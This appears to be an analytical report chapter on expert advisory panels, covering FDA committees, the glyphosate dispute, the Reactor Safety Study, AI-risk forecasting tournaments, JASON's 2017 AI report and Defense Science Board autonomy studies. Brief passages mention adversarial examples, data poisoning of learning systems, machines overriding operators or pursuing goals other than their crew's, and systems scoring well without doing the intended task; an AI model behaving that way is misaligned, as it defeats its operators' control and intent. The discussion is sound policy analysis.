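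Excluding people with ties can also leave panels short of expertise. The director of the FDA's drug centre said in 2011 that tighter rules had made it hard to fill vacancies with experienced people. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to measure what members with conflicts contribute by comparing votes with the FDA's final decisions. These members were about 40 per cent less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. Golec and Cooper take this as a sign of better judgment, but the FDA decides after hearing the committee, so agreement doesn't show that a member was right. When the FDA and a committee disagree, the FDA is usually more willing to approve, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. The institute that published Golec and Cooper's report also had a Pfizer lawyer among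 its overseers. Still, few others have tried to measure the value of these members' expertise.

Companies can reach a committee through members of the public who speak at its meetings. Of the 771 who spoke at the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, 284 disclosed a tie, nearly always to the drug's own maker, and in 47 cases the sponsor had flown the speaker in. Committees also include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' links with groups that drug companies fund.

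### Glyphosate

Members of a drug committee see the same data and answer the same question, so differences in their votes come from the members themselves. In the dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, the two agencies involved also had different data and answered different questions. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

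*How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) counted the laboratory tests for genetic damage that the two agencies cited. Manufacturers had commissioned some of the tests to satisfy regulators, and the rest came from published papers.

| Source of the tests | Pure glyphosate: tests finding damage | Weedkiller products: tests finding damage |
|---|---|---|
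| Manufacturers | 1 of 52 | 0 of 43 |
| Published papers | 35 of 52 | 49 of 65 |

The EPA relied mostly on the manufacturers' tests, while IARC relied mostly on published ones. The EPA considered 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables. Anyone who accepted one agency's set of tests would have found it hard to reach the other's conclusion.

Some of the gap comes from the type of test. More than half of the manufacturers' tests looked for mutations in bacteria, while nearly all the tests for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate came from published papers. Journals also prefer positive results, and manufacturers have good reason to prefer negative ones. Regulators' rules widen the gap by giving little weight to studies that do not follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of quality and record-keeping standards. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* criticises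 the EPA for this.

IARC's rule also left it with less of the animal evidence. It relied mainly on public, peer-reviewed work, so it used other agencies' published summaries of the manufacturers' studies on rats and mice. European Union assessors had the full reports and more of them, according to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. Most of the findings in those reports were negative, and the positive ones were inconsistent and appeared only at very high doses.

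The two bodies were also answering different questions. IARC assesses hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer, while nearly every other agency assesses risk, or whether it is likely to do so at the doses people encounter. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup*, regards this as a main reason to distrust IARC's label, and also disputes IARC's account of how it ran the process. But the EPA's assessment was also narrow. It covered residues in food and drinking water, but not the much higher exposure of a worker who carries a sprayer all day. Evidence at later trials showed that Monsanto's scientists knew by the early 2000s that other ingredients in Roundup probably increased absorption through the skin, and that they did not tell the EPA (*The roots of Roundup–non-Hodgkin lymphoma litigation in the USA*). The EPA had little reason to ask about this because it was assessing pure glyphosate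 in food.

The remaining factor is who made the assessments. EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA’s classification on glyphosate weed killer* reported that scientists in the EPA's own research office, and some on a panel the EPA convened, criticised its classification, so the choice of assessor did make some difference. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the evidence from human populations, because IARC and the EU assessors read the same published studies. IARC called them "limited evidence" of cancer, while the EU assessors thought them too contradictory even for that. These ratings differ by one grade, far less than the final verdicts do, and part of that gap reflects the animal and laboratory evidence, which affected how plausible each side found a link.

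Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from which studies each agency used and what question it asked, though nobody has tested this by having IARC's scientists review the EPA's evidence. The many regulators who sided with the EPA also shouldn't be counted as independent votes, because they read mostly the same company studies. In the error formula, that is a high correlation between members. IARC reaffirmed its finding in 2018, and the agencies still disagreed in 2025.

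### Reactor safety

Governments sometimes see how a second group judges a risk assessment they have already published. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972, partly to advise Congress on a law about the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed it. One of the commission's safety officials had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

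Rasmussen's team started with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would follow as each safety system worked or failed (an event tree). They then traced each system's failure back to the faults in pumps, valves and wiring that could cause it (a fault tree), and multiplied the probabilities. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, both happen together once in 100,000 years, provided the two failures are unrelated. They are related if one event can cause both, such as a fire that burns through the cables of several systems, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

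By the time the study came out in October 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over the regulatory work. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission said in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

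Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the commission, had misgivings about the study, and in July 1977 the commission appointed seven outsiders under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and others had taken no part in the argument. They came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund.

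Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the commission to use them more. They also accepted much of the study's ranking of accidents, including its conclusion that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error added a good deal to the risk. They complained that the commission had not changed its priorities to match.

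The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study team had lacked data for many components, could not quantify common-cause failures and in places had invented statistical methods that were wrong. It had also dismissed fires and earthquakes as negligible, for reasons that did not convince the reviewers. Other flaws made the estimate higher. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The reviewers also said the executive summary, the only part most politicians read, described the report poorly.

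One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. By the usual statistical rule, that record excludes only melt rates above about one in 100 per reactor per year, 200 times the study's estimate.

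In January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. The commission told its staff, in almost the same words as von Hippel's footnote, to note the difficulty of placing high confidence in estimates well below the values set by experience. Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the type the reviewers had said the commission was neglecting.

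The reviewers' task explains part of the result, since people asked to look for flaws usually find more uncertainty than the original team admitted. But the mix of members probably mattered too. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written by the institute alone, concluded that the study's numbers were most likely quite pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The institute's scientist on the mixed panel had signed a report in which the panel declined to say which way the numbers erred.

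### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The closest thing to a measurement for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, some were specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they competed to forecast well and to persuade one another.

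The median AI expert's final estimate was a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster's was about 2 per cent. Months of argument had not closed the gap. With the 10 per cent threshold used as an example in the previous section, a government would act on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about experts in general.

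By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
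| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Together, the four results probably favour the specialists' view by about 3 to 1, little more than a single question would. They are far from independent, because one surprise about how fast language models improve would affect all four. If they were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios.

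Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simple rules such as assuming that the current trend would continue. On climate technology the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they may have been right about AI only because specialists tend to believe in their own technology.

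The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-range questions and their view of the long-range risks, so being right about the pace of AI is little guide to who is right about the danger. People who choose to study AI risk often do so because it already worries them, so the 12 per cent may partly reflect who enters the field. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists thought this 9 per cent likely, and superforecasters 1 per cent.

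### What carries over to AI panels

The drug studies give more reason to worry about exclusive ties than about ties in general, and AI executives usually have exclusive ties because they work for one company and own a large amount of its stock. The reassuring result for people with ties to several firms probably does not apply to AI panels. Approving one drug tends to hurt its rivals, so a panelist with ties to both companies has conflicting incentives. But a report urging strict licensing of frontier AI would hurt most developers, and an investor with stakes in several of them would have a reason to oppose it for each stake.

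The effect on a vote also depends on the proportion of members with ties. If 10 members of a panel of 12 leaned toward the sponsor as heavily as members of sponsors' advisory boards did in Pham-Kanter's data, the sponsor would gain about 3.3 votes, enough to turn a 5 to 7 defeat into a win of about 8 to 4. A science council made up mostly of technology executives is closer to this case than to an ordinary drug committee.

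Each member's bias could be smaller on an AI panel than on a drug committee, because a drug vote can decide whether a company has a product to sell, while a general report on risk seldom costs anyone much money soon. But FDA staff write the question and examine the company's data before a drug committee meets, whereas an AI panel often chooses its own topics and depends on what companies decide to show it. Influence over the panel's topics or evidence cannot be detected by counting votes.

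The glyphosate dispute is a better guide there. A company may test a model with its safety filters on or off, much as a laboratory may test a pure chemical or the product on sale, and the measured danger can differ greatly between the two. A panel is in the EPA's position if it reads only the developer's tests, and in IARC's if it reads only published papers. It should decide which studies to admit before its members know the results.

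Rasmussen's team had failure records for many reactor parts, yet its error bounds were far too narrow. No such records exist for the AI disasters that people fear most. Lewis and colleagues advised analysts who lack such records to state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond outer bounds. For AI catastrophe, those bounds would have to include both the specialists' estimate and the superforecasters', and a panel drawn from only one group would be unlikely to set them that wide.

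## What did the independent scientists of JASON conclude about AI, and how has it held up?

Harold Lewis, who led the review of the reactor study, had earlier chaired JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. In January 2017 JASON reported to the Pentagon on AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. Few advisory bodies are as free of both industry and government, so the report is a good test of how much independence helps. JASON accurately described the weaknesses of the new AI systems but badly misjudged how general they would become.

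### How JASON works

Physicists founded JASON after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to draw younger scientists into defence work. All the original members were physicists, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), and theoretical physicists still predominate, though the group now also includes biologists, chemists, oceanographers, mathematicians and computer scientists. Members hold security clearances and spend part of each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from government agencies. About half of their work is classified.

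A steering committee of JASON members decides who joins. The non-profit MITRE Corporation hosts the meetings and provides secure rooms and computers, and its role as contractor keeps JASON outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

JASON has often disappointed its sponsors. It told the State Department that the noises diplomats had recorded in Cuba came from crickets, not a microwave weapon. In 2009 it found that the United States did not need a new generation of nuclear weapons. But members who are independent of their sponsors can still start with an opinion. In 1967 four members concluded in a study that nuclear weapons would be of little use to the United States in Vietnam. One of them, Steven Weinberg, later admitted that the study's conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning".

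JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of the Pentagon's advanced research, wanted to pick three new ones. JASON refused, and DARPA ended a 42-year-old contract. The group then had 50 members and a budget of $3.75 million a year, according to the Nautilus Institute. It soon found a new sponsor in the office that oversees DARPA.

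In late March 2019 the Pentagon ordered MITRE to wind JASON up by the end of April. Officials said they no longer needed the group's advice, according to WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. The Navy had recently abolished its own research advisory committee, and the Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw a wider move against independent advice. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, then hired JASON, so the group came to depend on money from an agency whose work it was checking. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* put the contract at $5 million for three studies, one of them a classified look at how the plutonium in warheads ages. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* pointed out that the agency was also promoting a plan to spend $1.7 trillion over 30 years on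 modernising nuclear weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists reported that in December 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to restore its old arrangement with JASON, but under its acquisition office instead of the research office that had let the contract lapse. A year later the House still had to add $3 million to the defence bill to cover JASON's overheads. MITRE kept the management contract, which was due to expire on 27 August 2026.

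That May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to run the programme afterwards. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* describes a group of about 70 scholars who meet at least four times a year. Because the research had to be unbiased, officials planned to consider only federally funded and university-affiliated research centres. Officials use such notices to gauge interest, and the notices do not commit the government to a new contract.

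### What the Pentagon asked

Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, sponsored JASON's AI study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In instructions reproduced in an appendix, his office assumed that the Pentagon should develop the science of AGI and asked how far that science had come.

JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" when asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way. It saw progress in some open-ended settings, such as city driving, but did not think general intelligence played any part in that progress. It also said that scientists did not understand social cognition well enough to build systems that users would trust.

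The Pentagon's last question mentioned a January 2015 open letter about the potential pitfalls of AI, and asked whether engineers could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted. JASON replied that verification was "at present, immature". The Pentagon had therefore asked about danger only as an engineering problem, and nobody had asked JASON to forecast AI's development or estimate the odds of a catastrophe. The military setting also affected which harms counted. JASON wrote that technology displacing soldiers' jobs is a benefit, not a social harm.

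Nine academics, seven government officials and one person from industry, Peter Norvig of Google, briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016. All the briefings were unclassified, and JASON heard nothing about the Pentagon's own AI development programmes. David Han, an official in Welby's office, arranged the briefings. JASON could choose its own members, but its sponsor chose the question and strongly influenced what evidence it heard.

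The report does not name the members who wrote it, so readers cannot check what stakes they had. This could matter for its long chapter on computer chips, where JASON expected graphics processors, of which Nvidia is the leading maker, to close essentially all of the gap with specialised chips for training AI.

### The weaknesses JASON saw early

In deep learning, engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, by giving it examples and changing the numbers until its answers improve. JASON thought the method was weak on what it called the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and "attackability". Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that depend on the training data and even on the order in which the data arrived. Two networks trained for the same job will have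 different numbers, and JASON expected them to disagree on unusual inputs.

Its main example was a photograph of a panda, which a network had identified correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers altered each pixel slightly, in a way calculated to push the network towards a wrong answer. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network now called it a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the network's output. JASON concluded that there would always be pockets of inputs that a network gets wrong. This part of the report has held up best, and some of its illustrations came from the briefing by Norvig, the only speaker from industry.

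JASON was right about this. AI companies now test their models far more heavily than anyone did in 2016, but they still cannot guarantee how a model will respond to every input, and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Intelligence analysts had a similar worry at the time. The head of the intelligence agencies' research arm told Scientific American that analysts were keen to use neural networks but did not want to give the secretary of defense a warning they could not explain.

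JASON also warned that some errors are much worse than others and that testers would struggle to anticipate all the serious ones. Charnetzki (2025) ran into this problem while planning tests for a language model that looks up documents before it answers. Even AI experts found it very difficult and slow to produce a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch.

JASON also wrote that, increasingly, only large organisations with big datasets and many processors could do cutting-edge research. This became far truer after 2017, which is a reason to doubt that university professors can judge the newest systems from published work.

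### The forecasts that events overtook

JASON wrote that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and that the technologies behind the AI boom might affect AGI "only modestly". Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design used in nearly all of today's leading models. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems and work through long tasks on its own. People still argue about whether to call this AGI, but progress is plainly no longer limited to one narrow domain at a time. The sceptical Brookings essay *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports an AI industry consensus that AGI will arrive by 2030 or sooner.

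The mistake came partly from treating AGI as a small research field. JASON placed it inside "knowledge representation and reasoning", one of seven typical branches of AI. Several of the briefers worked on programmes of this kind, such as computer models of how the mind is organised. JASON correctly judged that cognitive systems modelled on biology were not about to leap forward. But AGI is also a level of ability that researchers in another branch might reach without aiming for it, and a lack of progress in the field called AGI is weak evidence about whether they will.

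The report describes the training method that led to today's language models. JASON explained that researchers can feed a network with memory a sentence one word at a time and train it to produce the next word. The network builds up a representation of what it has read, which it can use to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. No person has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. Companies later used this method to train models on much of the text on the internet. Yet JASON listed the need for large labelled datasets among its main findings and treated ways around it as special cases.

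JASON also saw that networks improved when researchers increased network size, training data and computing power together. At the time, training a network took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations, or up to about three years on one of the fastest graphics processors. By 2023, training the largest models took more than 10²⁵ operations, or some 30,000 years on the same processor. JASON's chapter on hardware deals mainly with making chips and networks more efficient, but much of the growth came from companies buying tens of thousands of processors.

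| What JASON expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policy, more than technology, would hold back self-driving cars | Engineers needed years more work; Waymo opened the first fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Probabilistic models that need little data would remain a strong rival to deep learning | They remain useful in some fields, but neural networks lead in most |
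| Neural networks would become parts of larger systems, with conventional software supervising them | Partly right: models now use search engines, calculators and proof checkers, but the network usually decides when |
| Systems built from experts' hand-written rules would not leap forward | Right |

JASON's forecast about cars was too optimistic, so the group was not sceptical about everything. The forecast also conflicted with a later chapter of the same report, where JASON predicted that self-driving military vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work.

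### "At best uninformed"

The report's best-known passage is in its introduction. After quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk on the dangers of AI, JASON wrote that to "most computer scientists" the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed". The passage is not one of the report's eleven findings and does not answer any question the Pentagon asked.

Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* presented the judgment as JASON's own. JASON was describing other people's opinion, but it clearly agreed, adding that the fears "spring from dire predictions about one small area of research". As with the summary of the reactor study, a few sentences reached more people than the careful chapters behind them.

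JASON's evidence was a 2016 report by a panel of prominent AI researchers for Stanford University's AI100 project, not a survey of computer scientists. The report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which is a much weaker claim than JASON's. The panel looked ahead only to 2030, and a person can believe that a danger is decades away without thinking that those who worry about it are uninformed.

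A 2016 survey gives a better idea of what researchers thought. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, on the scale of human extinction, at 5 per cent. By the threshold formula given earlier, that chance justifies action if a missed danger would do more than 19 times the harm of a false alarm, which extinction surely would.

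Some of the concern also came from people working on the methods JASON praised. On 21 June 2016, six days before the briefings began, Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described how ordinary machine learning systems might cause accidents, for example by scoring well without doing the intended task. JASON's report cites an earlier speech recognition paper by Amodei for its data on training with many processors.

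The absence of an AI catastrophe since then doesn't show whether JASON was right, because Hawking's warning was about "full artificial intelligence", which did not exist in 2017. JASON dismissed the threat because it depended on a field making little progress, and that reason no longer holds. Neither does its claim about who was worried. JASON relied heavily on a textbook Yoshua Bengio co-wrote and cited several papers by Geoffrey Hinton. In 2023 both signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

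### Would people who built AI have done better?

Most people who worked on AI in 2016 gave the same answer as JASON, so its error probably didn't come from having professors, many of them physicists, judge a technology that companies were developing. The AI100 panel, which agreed with JASON, included researchers from Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The median respondent in Grace's survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. The same researchers expected AI to write a decent high-school essay by about 2026, but it could do so by 2022.

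Hinton has said he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. The error persisted after the JASON report. Four years later, the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included several technology executives, still wrote of "narrow and deep competencies" in *AI in Context*, and even the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress.

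A few people in industry expected AGI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Having one of them on the panel might have improved the report, but both had an interest in making AGI sound close, so the other members would have had good reason to discount what they said. Adding randomly chosen people from AI companies would probably have changed nothing, since they would have shared the other members' bias.

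JASON also heard from a well-informed dissenter, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig and had been warning publicly about advanced AI since 2014. He was the last speaker on JASON's list and spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. JASON's report describes his work on detecting nuclear tests, but its passage on existential threats names only Hawking and Musk, neither of them an AI researcher.

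A physics background does not seem to have been the obstacle either. The physicist Jared Kaplan was a lead author of the 2020 OpenAI study that showed how predictably language models improve as they grow.

JASON was also willing to disagree with its sponsor. Welby's office had written that the Pentagon must develop the science of AGI, but JASON advised it to keep its AGI spending modest. That was probably sound advice about the research programmes then called AGI. But JASON's reassurance about existential risk would have suited Google or Baidu very well, and critics would have called it industry capture if a panel of technology executives had written it.

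The wording of the question probably hurt JASON's assessment more than the choice of members did. Officials asked whether the breakthroughs had already happened, and "no" was a reasonable answer in 2016. Had they asked what neural networks might do with ten thousand times the computing power, JASON would have had to work through the consequences of its own chapter on scaling.

A second study, *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*, addressed what AI could realistically do for medicine within ten years, a question the Department of Health and Human Services had put to JASON, according to the department's account, *Hype to Reality*. In December 2017 JASON replied that AI was beginning to play a growing role in health care and that programs could already detect skin cancer about as well as dermatologists. JASON imagined people using their phones to check themselves every week for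 signs of cancer or heart disease. It also saw new opportunities for deception, the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported. Because so much of JASON's work is classified, it may have assessed newer AI models without the public knowing.

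## How did the Defense Science Board judge the risks of AI and autonomy?

In June 2016, the month JASON heard its first briefings on AI, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to adopt it quickly. The board had given much the same advice in 2012. Both times it described real dangers, some with foresight, but treated them mostly as reasons why soldiers, officials or the public might not trust the machines.

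The Pentagon created the board in 1956 on the advice of the second Hoover Commission, a review of how the federal government worked, according to RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026). Unlike JASON, the board came under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and the secretary of defense appointed its members from defence contractors, national laboratories and universities. Many were retired officers. The under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, whose office bought the Pentagon's weapons, ordered both of the board's main studies of autonomy.

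### The 2012 task force

A machine has autonomy when people let it decide and act within limits they have set. A missile that flies a fixed route is only automated, while a drone that chooses its own route around a storm has some autonomy.

In March 2010 the under secretary asked for a task force on autonomy. Its instructions, printed in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), set nine tasks. The task force was to find opportunities for "more aggressive application" of autonomy and identify the barriers to it, including "failures of imagination". Members also had to anticipate new vulnerabilities and comment on how useful the technology would be to enemies. At the end they were to deliver a roadmap for realising its battlefield potential "as rapidly and efficiently as possible".

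The under secretary did not expect the members to deal with any "particular matters", the legal term for the narrower questions that conflict-of-interest law covers. People from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, which all made military drones, could therefore advise on whether the military should use more autonomy. Of the 24 briefings the task force heard, six came from drone and weapons makers and one from the drone industry's trade association. Nearly all the others came from the armed forces and Pentagon offices, and none came from a university.

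The task force concluded that the military was using too little autonomy. It partly blamed the word itself, which it said misled journalists and some military leaders into thinking of "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". It wrote that people in fact supervise every autonomous system at some level. Four months later the Pentagon issued a directive that allowed the development of autonomous weapons, subject to a stricter review. The directive defined them as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on.

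The task force was most concerned about brittleness, a system's tendency to work well in situations its designers foresaw and fail abruptly in others. It linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

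The members also found that no unmanned system had completed formal operational testing before the military sent it to war. Testers were used to checking every path through a program, which is impractical when software reacts to changing surroundings. Most American drones had flown only where nobody could shoot at them, so the members warned about jamming, hacking and physical attack. They admitted they lacked the resources to examine hacking properly. More than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones, yet the members found little evidence that anyone was planning for the possibility that enemies would use them against the United States.

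The board recommended research on testing, adding enemy drones to war games, and training that would "explicitly build trust" in the machines. It also told the Pentagon to stop ranking systems by "levels of autonomy", because one machine can be at several levels at once. For example, a drone may fly itself while a person decides where to aim its camera.

One recommendation went against the contractors' interests. Manufacturers owned the software on most drones, so the Pentagon had to go back to the same company for every upgrade. The task force wanted the government to own the autonomy software, including the source code, so that any contractor or laboratory could improve it. Contractors might have hoped to win upgrade work on their rivals' drones, but they would have lost the exclusive right to upgrade their own.

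### The 2016 summer study

The second study was much larger. In November 2014 the under secretary asked the board which scientific, engineering and policy problems the Pentagon had to solve "to facilitate greater operational use of autonomy across all warfighting domains". The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written by a group of 59 members, concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and called for the Pentagon to adopt it faster, partly because enemies could buy the same technology.

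The board described six obstacles to trusting autonomous machines. A machine may reason in a way no person would, or fail to notice that conditions have moved outside those it was designed for. It may give its operators no view of what it is doing and no way to step in, or keep no record of why it acted. It may pursue a different goal from its crew, as in several airline accidents of the 1990s, when the flight computer might be set to climb while the pilots were trying to land. Clumsy interfaces can slow communication between people and machines. Finally, a machine that learns will change after deployment in ways its earlier tests did not cover.

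Ten years later, this list still covers many of the worries about AI agents. The members also pointed out that an enemy could "mis-train" a learning system by showing it misleading situations. A version of this, now called data poisoning, works on today's language models.

The members were more relaxed about machines overriding people. They accepted that designers might let a machine take control from its operator, for instance when the operator's orders contradicted each other. People would then call the machine "out of control", which the members considered "literally correct, but emotionally loaded".

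The board's warnings about enemies have held up best. It expected opponents to be less restrained in using lethal autonomous weapons and to send swarms of cheap drones that would use up the defenders' ammunition. Its example was a small drone that could carry a kilogram for 18 minutes and sold for $400 on the Chinese website Alibaba. Within months, Islamic State fighters in Iraq were dropping grenades from similar commercial drones, and both sides in Ukraine now use small drones in enormous numbers.

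Like JASON, the members expected little from general intelligence in the near term. They listed "general purpose, idea-based reasoning" among abilities that might arrive in the long term, and wrote that useful applications did not depend on it. Because they gave no dates, later events have contradicted their forecast less than JASON's.

The Federation of American Scientists observed in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. The board's study opens with a list of things to imagine, including a machine that controls "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses" while finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The members presented this as an advantage over slower opponents, but if both sides had such machines, an exchange could escalate before anyone understood it. None of the 26 recommendations in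 the study's closing table addresses that possibility.

Eleven of the board's recommendations were meant to speed up the adoption of autonomy across the Pentagon, although several were also safety measures, such as "red teams" that would attack American systems at every stage of development to find weaknesses. Ten more called for demonstrations, including an experimental minefield of lethal underwater drones. The last five proposed harder research problems, such as building a system to detect the causes of emerging social movements anywhere in the world in real time.

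The board's members knew about the public warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and others. JASON would soon call such warnings uninformed, but the board didn't dispute them. It worried that they might cause a backlash against harmless military uses of AI, and told officials to "anticipate cultural objections". It recommended that each autonomous programme have a communications plan explaining its safety measures, and that officials learn from the Army's experience of talking to the public about destroying chemical weapons. The board treated the warnings as a public relations problem, though its advice to disclose safety measures was sensible.

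### The members or the question?

The membership lists give little support to the idea that defence contractors, which profit when the Pentagon buys more drones, explain the board's enthusiasm. The table sorts members by the employer the board listed. It includes chairs and senior advisers but not staff.

| Employer | 2012 task force | 2016 summer study |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 6 | 7 |
| Military academies | 1 | 3 |
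| Government-funded laboratories and non-profit research centres | 1 | 16 |
| Companies, including consulting and investment firms | 4 | 17 |
| Private consultants | 1 | 15 |
| Government | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 59 |

University academics held 43 per cent of the seats in 2012, more than any other group, but only 12 per cent in 2016. The two panels still reached nearly the same conclusion. If academics had been restraining the contractors, the 2016 panel should have been noticeably keener on adoption, but it was only a little keener.

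This is a weak test, because six people served on both panels and the same office commissioned both. Another problem is that a quarter of the 2016 members are listed only as "private consultant", so readers cannot tell who their clients were.

The academics also had interests of their own. In 2012 they included specialists in robots, planning, machine learning and how people work with machines, and the task force recommended a research programme in those fields. The task force's replacement for "levels of autonomy" focused on collaboration between people and machines, the speciality of one member, David Woods of Ohio State University, and the bibliography includes at least eleven works that Woods co-wrote. People who spend their careers making autonomous machines work will naturally think the world should use more of them, so the members need not have acted cynically.

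The panels' mandates seem to have shaped their judgments more than the contractors did. Both mandates directed the panels to find ways to increase autonomy, on the assumption that more of it was good. A member who thought the Pentagon should slow down could have said so only by rejecting the assignment. Both panels therefore counted delay as a danger, which raises the amount of proof a warning needs before anyone acts on it.

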